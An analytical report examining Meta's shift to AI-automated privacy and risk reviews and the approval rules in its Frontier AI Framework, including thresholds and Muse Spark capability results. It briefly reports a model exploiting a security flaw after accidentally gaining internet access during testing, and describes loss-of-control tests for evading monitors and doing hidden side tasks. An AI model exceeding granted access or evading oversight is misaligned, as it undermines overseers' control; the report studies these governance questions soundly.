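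Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024 describes reviews in which privacy experts from several departments assessed a project and decided what had to change before launch. People who disagreed about the risks or remedies had to take the dispute to product and policy leaders, and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) confirms that updates could not go out to billions of users until the risk assessors had approved them. The reviewers therefore had sign-off, though Zuckerberg could overrule them.

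It's hard to tell how often they used it. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) gives one example, in which a review delayed a program of grants for small businesses in Europe until the company had checked its safeguards for the data involved. A grant program is probably easier to delay than an Instagram feature meant to win users from TikTok. There was also some doubt about the reviewers' independence. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) lists areas for improvement from the first outside assessment under the new order, including making the privacy organization more effective as an independent compliance function.

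Human review would not have caught every problem. In a later proposal to tighten its 2020 order, the FTC alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let children join group chats and video calls with contacts their parents hadn't approved. Those errors predate the order, but they show a general limit of reviewing plans. The plan for the app was sound, so an expert who read only the plan would have missed the errors in the code. Software that scans code may be better at finding such errors, and by 2024 Meta had automated the check that engineers had built the safeguards they agreed to. It also reused decisions from past reviews of similar projects.

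### Product teams get the final say

The reviewers lost some of their authority before most of the automation arrived. In February 2025, Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* (The Information) that executives thought the reviews had slowed launches. According to a passage quoted by Social Media Today, privacy teams would have less power to delay a product, and product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable.

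Within a few months, Meta automated the paperwork for product risk reviews and reduced the reviewers' role from signing off to advising. It could have made either change without the other. Because it made both, it is difficult to tell how much of what happened afterward was due to the AI.

### The new process, step by step

Protti announced the new process to employees in March 2025, and Meta expanded it through April and May, according to Allyn and Bond, who saw internal documents. It works like this:

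1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system returns an "instant decision".
3. The decision identifies areas of risk and lists requirements for dealing with them.
4. The product team confirms that it has met the requirements, and can then launch.
5. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

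Steps 1 and 4 rely on the product team's own account of its work. Suppose a team builds a map that shows teenagers where their friends are. The team describes the map accurately in the questionnaire but doesn't mention that a stranger can become a "friend" with one tap, because nobody on the team has thought about that. An experienced reviewer might ask about this, and so might a well-designed AI system. If the system doesn't ask, the team will get a list of requirements for location data, meet all of them and launch.

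Step 5 changes the reviewers' position most. Human review used to be the default, but according to Allyn and Bond, the teams building the products now decide whether to have one. Those teams have launch dates to meet, which a review might delay.

### What "up to 90%" referred to

NPR reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments, the report's best-known figure. This is a share of assessments, not of reviewers replaced or of total risk handled by AI. It was also a planned maximum, and Meta has not published the share it actually reached. Protti likewise described the aim as automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90% of cases.

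Meta's plans for youth safety and integrity reviews were less certain. The documents showed that Meta was "considering" automation for sensitive areas, including youth risk, AI safety, violent content and falsehoods. Some news coverage did not clearly distinguish this from a decision to automate them. However, Allyn and Bond also expected the AI system to approve most changes to Meta's algorithms and content-sharing rules, and such changes can easily affect teenagers or the spread of false stories.

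An internal announcement said that decisions and oversight for products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. The EU's Digital Services Act is a likely reason, since it requires Meta to police its platforms more strictly. As NPR describes it, the announcement didn't promise that a person in that office would read every questionnaire.

### Meta's account

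Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions. It gave a similar statement to Fortune (2025), without confirming or denying the details of NPR's report.

Quite possibly, 90% of Meta's launches really are low-risk. Many of the 1,400 reviews a month must concern small changes that resemble earlier ones, and having a lawyer read every one of these is a poor use of the lawyer's time. But somebody has to decide which launches are low-risk before anyone has examined them closely.

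Meta gave a fuller description in March 2026, in Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. It says Meta was turning its Privacy Review into a broader Risk Review that also covers safety and security. AI fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on them. In most cases AI does "a first pass", and experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Protti describes the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

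This sounds more cautious than the process in NPR's documents, where most teams got an instant decision and no human review. Meta may have added checks during the year. But Protti doesn't specify whether "double checking" means that an expert looks at every decision or, say, one in fifty. He also gives no results to support his statement that "the results are clear."

The 2026 edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports that Meta now reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, 29% more than before. Meta has written hundreds of reusable requirements, such as one to delete a user's data within a set time after a request. If a product falls outside them, as some AI products do, senior experts decide what to do and Meta turns their decision into a new requirement. This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about the same question repeatedly, but a mistake by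 the experts would then affect every later product under that requirement.

The new edition's section on risk review no longer includes the passage about taking disputes to the chief executive. Meta may still escalate disputes this way, but there would be fewer to escalate if product teams have the final say.

### The job cuts of October 2025

About five months after NPR's report, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Protti told employees in a memo that better technology had reduced the need for some roles, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), which summarizes a Business Insider story. He didn't give a number. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) cites the New York Times' figure of more than 100, and insiders who said most of those employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

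If that description is right, the scope of automated review may have widened between May and October. Meta was only considering automated integrity reviews in May, but by October it had decided that it needed fewer people to do them.

GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* says the cuts affected product risk program managers, shared services, and a team called GSP, which Meta folded into a new Regulatory Compliance Programs group. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* suggests that these teams were responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. It also notes that the parts of the memo quoted in the press mention automation and standard processes but not AI, so the cuts may partly reflect ordinary consolidation after years of fast hiring. CPO Magazine includes AI safety staff among those affected, but that claim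 needs better support because the article dates the memo to October 29, days after other outlets had reported it.

A hundred people would be about 3% of the 3,000 who worked on privacy. The share of launch reviewers cut could be much larger, because most of the 3,000 may never have reviewed a launch. For example, Meta would have cut a third of its reviewers if it had 300, or two-thirds if it had 150.

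### A worked example with 1,000 launches

A hypothetical example illustrates what outsiders would need to know to judge the system. Suppose Meta has 1,000 launches to review, and 20 are seriously risky. An automated sorting step sends 100 to experts and clears the other 900, so Meta has automated 90% of its reviews.

If the sorting step catches 80% of the risky launches, 16 of the 20 go to the experts, along with 84 harmless ones. The other 4 go out without any expert having seen them. In general:

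risky launches that pass unseen = risky launches × miss rate = 20 × 0.20 = 4

The share automated doesn't appear in this formula. Changing it while holding the miss rate fixed makes no difference to the result:

| Sent to experts | Share automated | Miss rate | Risky launches that pass unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 90% | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 10 |
| 300 | 70% | 20% | 4 |
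| 300 | 70% | 50% | 10 |

A company that automates 90% of its reviews with a good sorting step lets through far fewer dangerous products than one that automates 70% with a bad one. In practice, the share of reviews automated and the number of dangerous products missed are linked, because a more cautious system sends more launches to people and so usually misses fewer. But readers can infer very little about safety from "up to 90%" alone, even though it tells them a lot about the experts' workload.

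Accuracy would be a misleading substitute for the miss rate. Of the 900 launches the system cleared, 896 were harmless, so Meta could truthfully report that 99.6% of its automated approvals were correct even though the system had missed a fifth of the serious risks.

Audits can mislead in the same way. If auditors pick 100 of the 900 cleared launches at random, they have a 62% chance of missing all 4 bad ones. They would have to check 474, more than half, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors can do much better by choosing launches that look suspicious, such as those involving children or location data. A company that says only that it audits its decisions could be using either method.

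The same test applies to the old system. If busy people reviewed all 1,000 launches and missed 30% of the risky ones, 6 got through. The new system would then be better if the experts, who now read only 100 cases, missed fewer than 2 of the 16 risky ones sent to them. Meta hasn't published a miss rate for its human reviewers either, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison with real numbers.

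Even at the small rate in this example, with 1,800 reviews a month, about 86 seriously risky launches a year would reach users without an expert seeing them.

### Objections from former employees and EPIC

Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, raised a concern about the questionnaire, telling Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger accepted that automation could streamline reviews but thought that pushing it too far would make them worse. Meta's best answer is that it also scans teams' code and audits decisions, so it doesn't rely only on what teams write down. Meta also describes privacy as a core component of engineers' performance evaluations. Krieger's complaint that privacy isn't the main thing Meta judges them on could still be right, because an engineer can do adequately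 on privacy and be promoted for launching early.

An unnamed former executive made a broader objection, that launching more things faster with less scrutiny and opposition creates higher risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people can only do so much in a given time, so a company that wants both speed and quality will have to use more AI, with human checks on it. This partly addresses the concern about scrutiny, since a tired reviewer with too many cases is not much of a safeguard. It addresses the loss of opposition less well, because a reviewer with sign-off could refuse to approve a launch, and a better questionnaire doesn't replace that power.

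Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outsiders examine each new Meta product closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Protti's account suggests in response that AI can find problems while engineers are still writing the code and fix them with little effort. If so, outsiders should find fewer embarrassing problems after launch, and Meta could count them.

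The privacy group EPIC objects to any use of AI to review product risks. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that AI reproduces patterns from its training, so it will miss new risks and copy the standards of Meta's past approvals, including the bad ones. They also argue that a good assessment depends on social context, such as who will use a product and how it could affect them.

The claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. A language model can suggest ways for a stalker to misuse a feature that didn't exist when the model was trained, and Meta doesn't have to train it on old approvals. Meta also says it sends products that its requirements don't cover to senior experts, though this only helps if someone notices that a product isn't covered. The concern that AI will copy bad standards is stronger, because an AI reviewer given a harmful rule will apply it thousands of times. People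 also apply harmful rules, and human staff approved the ones that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also fear that executives will use the AI to hide who made a decision, and that Meta is removing employees who might object or become whistleblowers. Protti answers that people still make the rules for how Meta uses and oversees the AI. That makes someone responsible for the system but not necessarily for a particular launch. The FTC order helps a little, because every quarter Zuckerberg must receive a list of all the privacy decisions from the previous quarter. He would find it hard to claim he didn't know about the program, even if he didn't read the whole list.

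### Who could measure the miss rate

EPIC wants regulators to make companies assess the risks of their products and publish the assessments, so that independent experts and the public can examine them. Meta already has an outside assessor for privacy. The 2020 order requires the assessor to test how well Meta's privacy program works and identify any gaps, without relying primarily on what Meta's managers say. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through a two-year assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. The switch to automated review looks like this kind of change.

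The assessor also receives the quarterly lists of decisions and meets a committee of independent directors without management present. With that access, it could draw a sample of automated approvals, have experts review them again and estimate how many risks the system missed. Under the order's timetable, a two-year assessment period began around April 2025, just as Meta was expanding the system. It should end around April 2027, with the assessment due within 60 days. The assessment will go to the FTC, not the public, and won't cover misinformation or most harms to teenagers.

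Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the $5 billion settlement. If Meta wins, the FTC may have to go through the court to change the rules for reviews, including any rule that a person must take part in them.

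## Who may approve a frontier model under Meta's written rules

Risk review covers changes to Meta's apps. Meta has separate rules for its most capable models, called the Framework, which have named the people who decide since April 2026. A release needs the approval of the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the lab that trains the models.

### The versions of the Framework

In May 2024, Meta and other AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025.

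AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the Framework marked version 1.1, with the same date. Meta's change log lists the initial version and version 2.0, but not version 1.1. Meta (2025) still calls version 1.1 "the first iteration", so any edits were probably minor. Version 2.0, dated April 7, 2026, appears to be the latest. Meta promises an update at least every twelve months, so the next one is due by April 2027.

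Under version 1.1, "a leadership team" would approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta didn't say who was on the team or what happened when its members disagreed. It also left the final judgment of a model's uplift to unnamed "senior-level decision-makers". Version 2 is clearer about who is responsible, but it may also have given the decision to fewer people. The two people it names both work on the models, while a leadership team could have included a lawyer or a policy executive.

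Meta also tightened the rules by changing which models they cover. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, although the introduction said "match or exceed". By the glossary's definition, a Llama model that trailed its rivals needed no approval under the Framework. Version 2 covers a new model if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own existing models, or if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ calculations.

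### From plan to release

Version 2 divides the process into three stages, called "anticipate", "evaluate and mitigate" and "decide".

In the "anticipate" stage, staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do, how much computing power it will need and how Meta plans to deploy it. They choose a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and elsewhere, to judge whether the new model is developing as expected. They also hold workshops with experts to look for new ways a model could lead to catastrophe. Meta describes a "centralized review process" that keeps senior people involved throughout, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the model before training starts. Meta may therefore have spent a lot of money on the model before anyone has to make a formal decision.

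In the "evaluate and mitigate" stage, staff test the model, usually without its safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then assign it a risk threshold, which determines the security and other measures it needs. Staff add the safeguards and test those too. Meta withholds some tests from the training teams so they can't tune the model to pass them. This partly makes up for having testers and trainers in the same organization.

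In the "decide" stage, staff estimate the residual risk, usually by assessing how much the model would still help with each threat scenario with safeguards in place. The research or product teams review the estimate, along with people from other departments "as needed". The decision-maker can then ask for more tests or information, require more safeguards, or approve the model.

The Framework does not include rejection as a possible outcome for a model, although a privacy review under the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 order can end in one. Someone could still block a model by demanding more safeguards indefinitely, but that is harder to keep up under pressure than a plain no, because people can ask after each new safeguard whether the model can ship now.

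Before fully releasing a model, Meta may give it to a limited percentage of a product's users, for example to compare two versions. Meta calls this a controlled deployment. It can be large, since one percent of a billion users is ten million people. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, staff must make a preliminary assessment and deal with any materially higher risk before the deployment. Meta doesn't name an approver for this step.

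### "And", "or" and "and/or"

Meta's wording about the two decision-makers changes from clause to clause:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Assign the risk threshold (section 2.1.2) | Chief AI officer **and** director |
| Oversee tighter access to a critical-risk model's weights (section 3.3) | Chief AI officer **and/or** director |
| Approve deployment (section 2.1.3) | Chief AI officer **or** director |
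| Approve deployment (section 2.3) | Chief AI officer |
| Confirm changes to the Framework (section 5.1) | Director **and** chief AI officer |

The two clauses on deployment conflict if read literally. Section 2.1.3 lets either the chief AI officer or the director approve a model. Under Section 2.3, deployment happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer", who also supervises the director. The most sensible reading is that either person can send a model back for more work, but only the chief AI officer can release it.

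Wang can block a release that the director wants, but not the other way round. If the director thinks a model's safeguards are too weak and Wang thinks they are good enough, the director can demand more, but Wang is the director's boss and can approve the model under either clause. If the director is satisfied and Wang isn't, section 2.1.3 on its own would let the director release the model, but section 2.3 would stop the release.

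The director has the most formal power earlier, when the two of them assign the risk threshold together. If the director won't agree that a model is "moderate or lower", the model has no agreed rating, and Meta has no written rule for settling the disagreement. But this power only affects which safeguards the model needs, and doesn't let the director veto a finding that they worked.

Meta could remove the ambiguity by changing "or" to "and" in section 2.1.3 and adding the director to section 2.3. The director would still report to Wang, but Wang would have to overrule a written refusal instead of simply approving the model.

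Wang decides whether a model is safe enough, but Meta also hired Wang to get its models built, which is a strong reason to want releases. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) describes the company as accelerating its AI push under Wang. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Muse Wonder came out in October, Wang told Bloomberg that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, having said much the same about Muse Spark 1.3 a month earlier. This doesn't mean that Wang approves models carelessly, since a chief AI officer also has a lot to lose from a disaster and knows the models better than a lawyer would.

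### Whether anyone else can refuse

The Framework mentions several people and groups besides Wang and the director, but gives none of them a veto over a model.

Reviewers from other departments can advise, but they look at the residual risk estimate only "as needed", and Meta doesn't say who decides when they are needed.

An internal governance function "periodically reviews" how Meta manages risk and oversees compliance in the product teams. Meta promises it enough access and resources. It could discover that someone had skipped a required test, but its review may come months after the release. Meta mentions "product teams" here but not the researchers who train the models.

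Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" system. In the usual version, the people who take a risk manage it day to day, separate risk and compliance staff check their work, and internal auditors check both groups. Under such a system, Wang's organization would be the first line, and someone outside it would challenge its judgments. Meta doesn't say which teams make up the other lines or what they can do if they disagree with Wang.

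Meta also says that its company-wide risk review applies to new launches and must show that risks are "sufficiently mitigated", which suggests a second approval step. However, product teams reportedly gained the final say over acceptable privacy risks in 2025, and AI now does much of the reviewing. The Framework does not make clear whether a risk reviewer could hold up a new Muse model because of the risk of a biological attack.

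The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but Meta doesn't promise to show the board a preparedness report before a release or to consult it about a particular model. Mark Zuckerberg chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors are unlikely to overrule him even if consulted.

Zuckerberg has no role under the Framework, though as chief executive he could stop a release or press Wang to make one. He is therefore the only person an outsider can identify who could overrule Wang, and his power to do so has no connection to safety.

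### The three risk thresholds

The threshold a model gets depends on threat scenarios, which are specific routes to a catastrophe. In one of them, a small group of people with little or moderate skill succeeds at complex chemical or biological work. The 2025 and 2026 versions both have three levels, but the tests and the consequences differ:

| Level | 2025 test | 2025 rule | 2026 test | 2026 rule |
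|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Gives significant uplift toward a scenario but doesn't enable it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
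| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy |

Under the 2025 glossary, a model can "uniquely enable" a scenario only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", which is a very demanding test. Suppose a Meta model could guide a small group through making a chemical weapon, and a rival's public model could do it equally well. The attack could happen without Meta's model, so that model would not reach the critical level. Under version 2, a model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, so Meta's model would be at least high risk, whatever its rivals had released.

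Version 2 also explains in more detail how to apply the levels. A model that does well enough on Meta's simple hacking puzzles is provisionally rated high, and Meta won't go ahead with that deployment until it has finished harder tests. This is one of the few rules that block a launch without anyone having to object. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

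Version 2 adds loss of control, which has its own two-step assessment. Staff first check for basic warning signs, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or carry out a hidden side task without doing noticeably worse at its main one. If a model has any of these abilities, staff run harder tests, including checks of whether it can do the research of a senior Meta engineer or evade a monitoring system.

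For a model that has reached the checkpoint, Meta's examples of acceptable results are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behavior in agents. If Meta had in mind the agentic misalignment test on which Muse Spark scored 47.7, the limit was barely above the score of the first model it applied to. Meta published version 2 alongside its first Muse Spark results, so whoever set the limits could have known the model's scores. Muse Spark 1.1 scored much better, so Meta could set a far stricter limit next time.

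### From "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

In 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". In 2026 it changed the heading of that rule to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement and mentioned this change only in the change log.

Meta seems to have given up a promise to stop development. A company that has just spent a great deal on a model can always find some safeguard to try, and the new table lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable". The old rule was also easier for an employee to invoke, because asking why work hasn't stopped is simpler than arguing about whether a mitigation is sufficient.

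But the old promise was weaker than it sounded. The 2025 text sets out what would happen after the pause:

1. Meta would add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate, as far as possible.
2. It would look for other barriers between the scenario and an actual catastrophe.
3. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to the Framework and rate the model again, possibly at a lower level.
4. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had adequate safeguards.

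Meta could end the pause by finding an effective safeguard or by deciding that an attacker would still face another obstacle. It could also avoid the critical rating by choosing a narrower deployment, since the rule applied only if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the deployment it had proposed. The scenario also had to be impossible without the model. It is hard to think of a realistic case that would have triggered the rule while other companies had models of similar ability.

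Version 2 also keeps a conditional stop in the text below its table. Meta says it will continue developing a critical-risk model only if it has finished its risk assessments and put in place safeguards that it has shown reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It describes strict limits on access to the weights as "functionally incompatible" with active development, since developers need to work with the model. A reader could conclude that work must stop until the safeguards are ready.

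The best argument for the change is that a ban on development would also block safety work. In both versions, Meta defines development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model. Read literally, a ban would stop engineers from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and might stop them from testing it. But Meta could have kept the word "stop" and added an exception for safety work to the old rule.

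Version 2 also addresses danger that arises before release. The 2025 thresholds were based on threat scenarios involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The new critical level applies if continuing to train a model, or building tools around it, could itself contribute to a catastrophe. This makes sense now that the Framework covers loss of control.

More models should reach the upper levels under version 2, but reaching them has fewer automatic consequences. Whether this makes Meta safer depends on who judges the safeguards, which is again a question about Wang. A weakness of both versions is that Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical-risk model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The rule for high-risk models has no such exception, so Meta can cite commercial reasons for weaker protection only for its most dangerous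 models.

The change at the high level has mattered more so far. "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta has used the new rule. Meta reported in July that it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high threshold in two areas before safeguards. It released the model after judging the residual risk moderate or lower. Meta also released Muse Wonder after it could not rule out high risk for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026). Although its heading suggested otherwise, the 2025 text would probably have allowed releases like these too, since its instructions were to bring high-risk models down to moderate risk.

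### Where employees can take their concerns

An employee may be the only person in a position to report that Meta is breaking the Framework. In Version 2, Meta promises employees a way to report suspected violations confidentially or anonymously and get regular updates on their reports. It also promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith or refuses to do something unlawful. In April 2026, Meta described this protocol as still under development.

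Wang, the director and the internal governance function would see every report. That is sensible for a missed test or a leaky server, because those people can fix the problem. It works badly if the complaint is that Wang approved a model too early. Wang would receive the complaint and could sometimes guess who wrote it, since few people know the details of a weapons test. The governance function would also see it, but Meta doesn't say whether it could investigate Wang or go to the board.

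The promise also leaves a gap for people who refuse to take part in a release. Meta protects employees who decline to break the law, but it doesn't say it protects those who decline to sign a lawful residual risk estimate they believe is wrong.

Employees also know how Meta has treated a prominent critic. In March 2025, Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, over *Careless People*, her harsh memoir of working there. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book because she had promised in a 2017 severance agreement not to disparage the company. At a Senate hearing the next month, Senator Josh Hawley attacked Meta for threatening damages of $50,000 per violation, even for true statements. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations about its executives.

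Wynn-Williams worked on policy, not AI safety, and publishing a memoir is very different from filing an internal report, so her case is poor evidence of how Meta would treat an engineer who used the new protocol. It is better evidence of what might happen to an engineer who got no answer, left and spoke to a journalist. Meta could reduce fear of that outcome by promising not to enforce non-disparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns, as Anthropic did in its 2025 safety policy.

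### What California's law makes binding

Meta wrote the first Framework voluntarily, and nobody could have fined it merely for ignoring the text. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, changed that by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or about whether it is following its framework.

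A developer can write a separate document to comply with SB 53, so it matters which document Meta relies on. Meta appears to have written Version 2 with the law in mind. Version 2 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ calculations to define a frontier model, and its section on reporting concerns uses the law's phrase "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

If version 2 is the document that applies, the exact wording of its rules has legal consequences. If a model passed the threshold on the hacking puzzles and Meta released it without running the harder tests, Meta would have broken its own written rule, and California's attorney general could sue. But if Wang approved a model over the director's written objection, Meta would still have followed its procedure.

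SB 53 doesn't require an independent approver. A developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model, and how its internal governance makes sure that staff follow the framework, but it can choose what those processes are. This gives developers some incentive to write vaguely, since a promise to keep risk "within acceptable levels" is much harder to break than a promise to stop. Meta deserves some credit for including test scores that a court could check, although it calls many of them examples.

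The penalty is also small for a company of Meta's size, at up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A lawsuit would probably hurt Meta more by making internal documents public than through the penalty.

SB 53 goes further than Meta's own protocol in protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't use a contract to prevent them from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. Meta's text has no such exception for the chief AI officer. Meta's promise extends to all employees, however, while this part of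 SB 53 may not protect an engineer outside the risk teams. Neither Meta's promise nor this part of the law protects someone who goes to the press.

### The European code that Meta did not sign

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The code was meant to help companies follow the AI Act, but Joel Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

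Although Meta refused to sign the code, it is still bound by the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be billions of dollars, a far bigger threat than SB 53. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show it some other way. The Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

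The refusal also matters for who approves a model. The code's safety chapter lists steps a company can take to show that it has divided responsibility properly. One is to have risk monitored by an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Meta's arrangement would not fit that step, because Wang leads model development and the director reports to Wang. Meta could argue that the Act itself doesn't require this separation. Meta gave broader reasons for refusing, so there's no basis for saying that it refused in order to keep Wang in charge.

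Publishing model weights might reduce Meta's paperwork in Europe, but probably not for its largest models. Constantin points out that a genuinely free and open model is exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, and that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights. The exemption doesn't apply to models the Act treats as a systemic risk. By default, these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Meta's definition of frontier AI.

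### Approval at other developers

Other companies also let insiders decide whether to release their models. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and version 2 of Meta's rules. These companies revise their rules often, so the entries apply only to those versions.

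| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Can review and reverse decisions |
| Anthropic | Internal reviewers and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision before a release goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An unnamed "governance function" | Not specified |
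| Meta | Research and product teams, others as needed | Chief AI officer | General oversight of compliance |

None of the four companies gives the final say to someone with no stake in the company's success. OpenAI's chief executive is as eager to release models as Wang is, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025 was also its chief science officer. Google DeepMind's wording is about as vague as Meta's old phrase "leadership team".

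At Meta, the head of model development decides whether to approve a frontier model, while at OpenAI and Anthropic the decision goes up to the chief executive, who also has to consider the rest of the company. Unlike Meta, those two companies also involve their boards in individual decisions. Meta could adopt either rule without delaying most releases by more than a few days.

Anthropic has since revised its arrangements. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list governance and review changes, and include a section on the review it carries out before using a model internally. Meta's position on internal use is less clear. It counts internal use as a form of deployment, which would seem to require Wang's approval, but adds that not every requirement applies to every form of deployment. Meta also says that loss of control may be about as likely with a model only its employees can use as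 with a publicly released one.

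## How release decisions have gone in practice

Meta's written rules give safety staff little formal power over a release, but the staff may still have informal influence. Evidence of that influence would be a decision to withhold a model, delay it, release it in a more limited form, or add a safeguard that lost Meta customers, if the decision could be traced to something the safety staff had found. A delay because the servers weren't ready wouldn't count, and neither would an inexpensive filter that the product team wanted anyway.

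### Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards

The best-documented case is Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on July 9, 2026. As usual, Meta ran most of its dangerous-capability tests on a version without safeguards. The biggest change since version 1.0 was in hacking:

| Test | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved on one try | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Same puzzles, solved at least once in ten tries | 79.0% | 97.0% |
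| Hardest of those puzzles, one try | 27.5% | 76.1% |
| Separate attack skills, one try | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Known flaws reproduced in real open-source software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Multi-stage network attacks completed at least once in 20 tries | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Both versions passed the 75% threshold that triggers harder tests. Version 1.1 did better than its predecessor on those tests but was well short of the best models. It gained a foothold in six of the ten simulated networks, up from three, but completed only one attack in 200 attempts. Given a known flaw in real software, it wrote a working attack in 5 of 869 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 129, though in a different setup.

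An outside company, Irregular, wrote the tests of network attacks and the separate tests of attack skills. Its *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the company's own evaluation of the model on them. A month later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access during testing, as The Information had first reported. Fortune's account doesn't identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

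### Why Meta couldn't rule out "high"

Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out the model posing a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards. The model had become better at hacking, and the API would let outside developers give it tools and write their own standing instructions for it. Meta says it adopted the high rating "conservatively". This looks like real caution, because the staff could have argued for a lower rating based on the model's 5 successes out of 869 on one of the hardest tests.

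Without safeguards, version 1.0 already had a high rating for chemical and biological risk. Version 1.1 scored slightly better on virology troubleshooting (52.0%, up from 49.7%) and much better on biological design tasks (55.2 out of 100, up from 39.2). Its molecular biology score fell by about a point. Meta found no new kind of risk and kept the high rating.

In the report's opening summary, Meta writes that it cannot rule out that the model reaches the high threshold for chemical and biological risk or for cybersecurity. In the governance section, it writes that the model "reaches" the threshold for chemical and biological risk and might reach it for cybersecurity. The different wording didn't affect the decision, because Meta applied safeguards in both areas.

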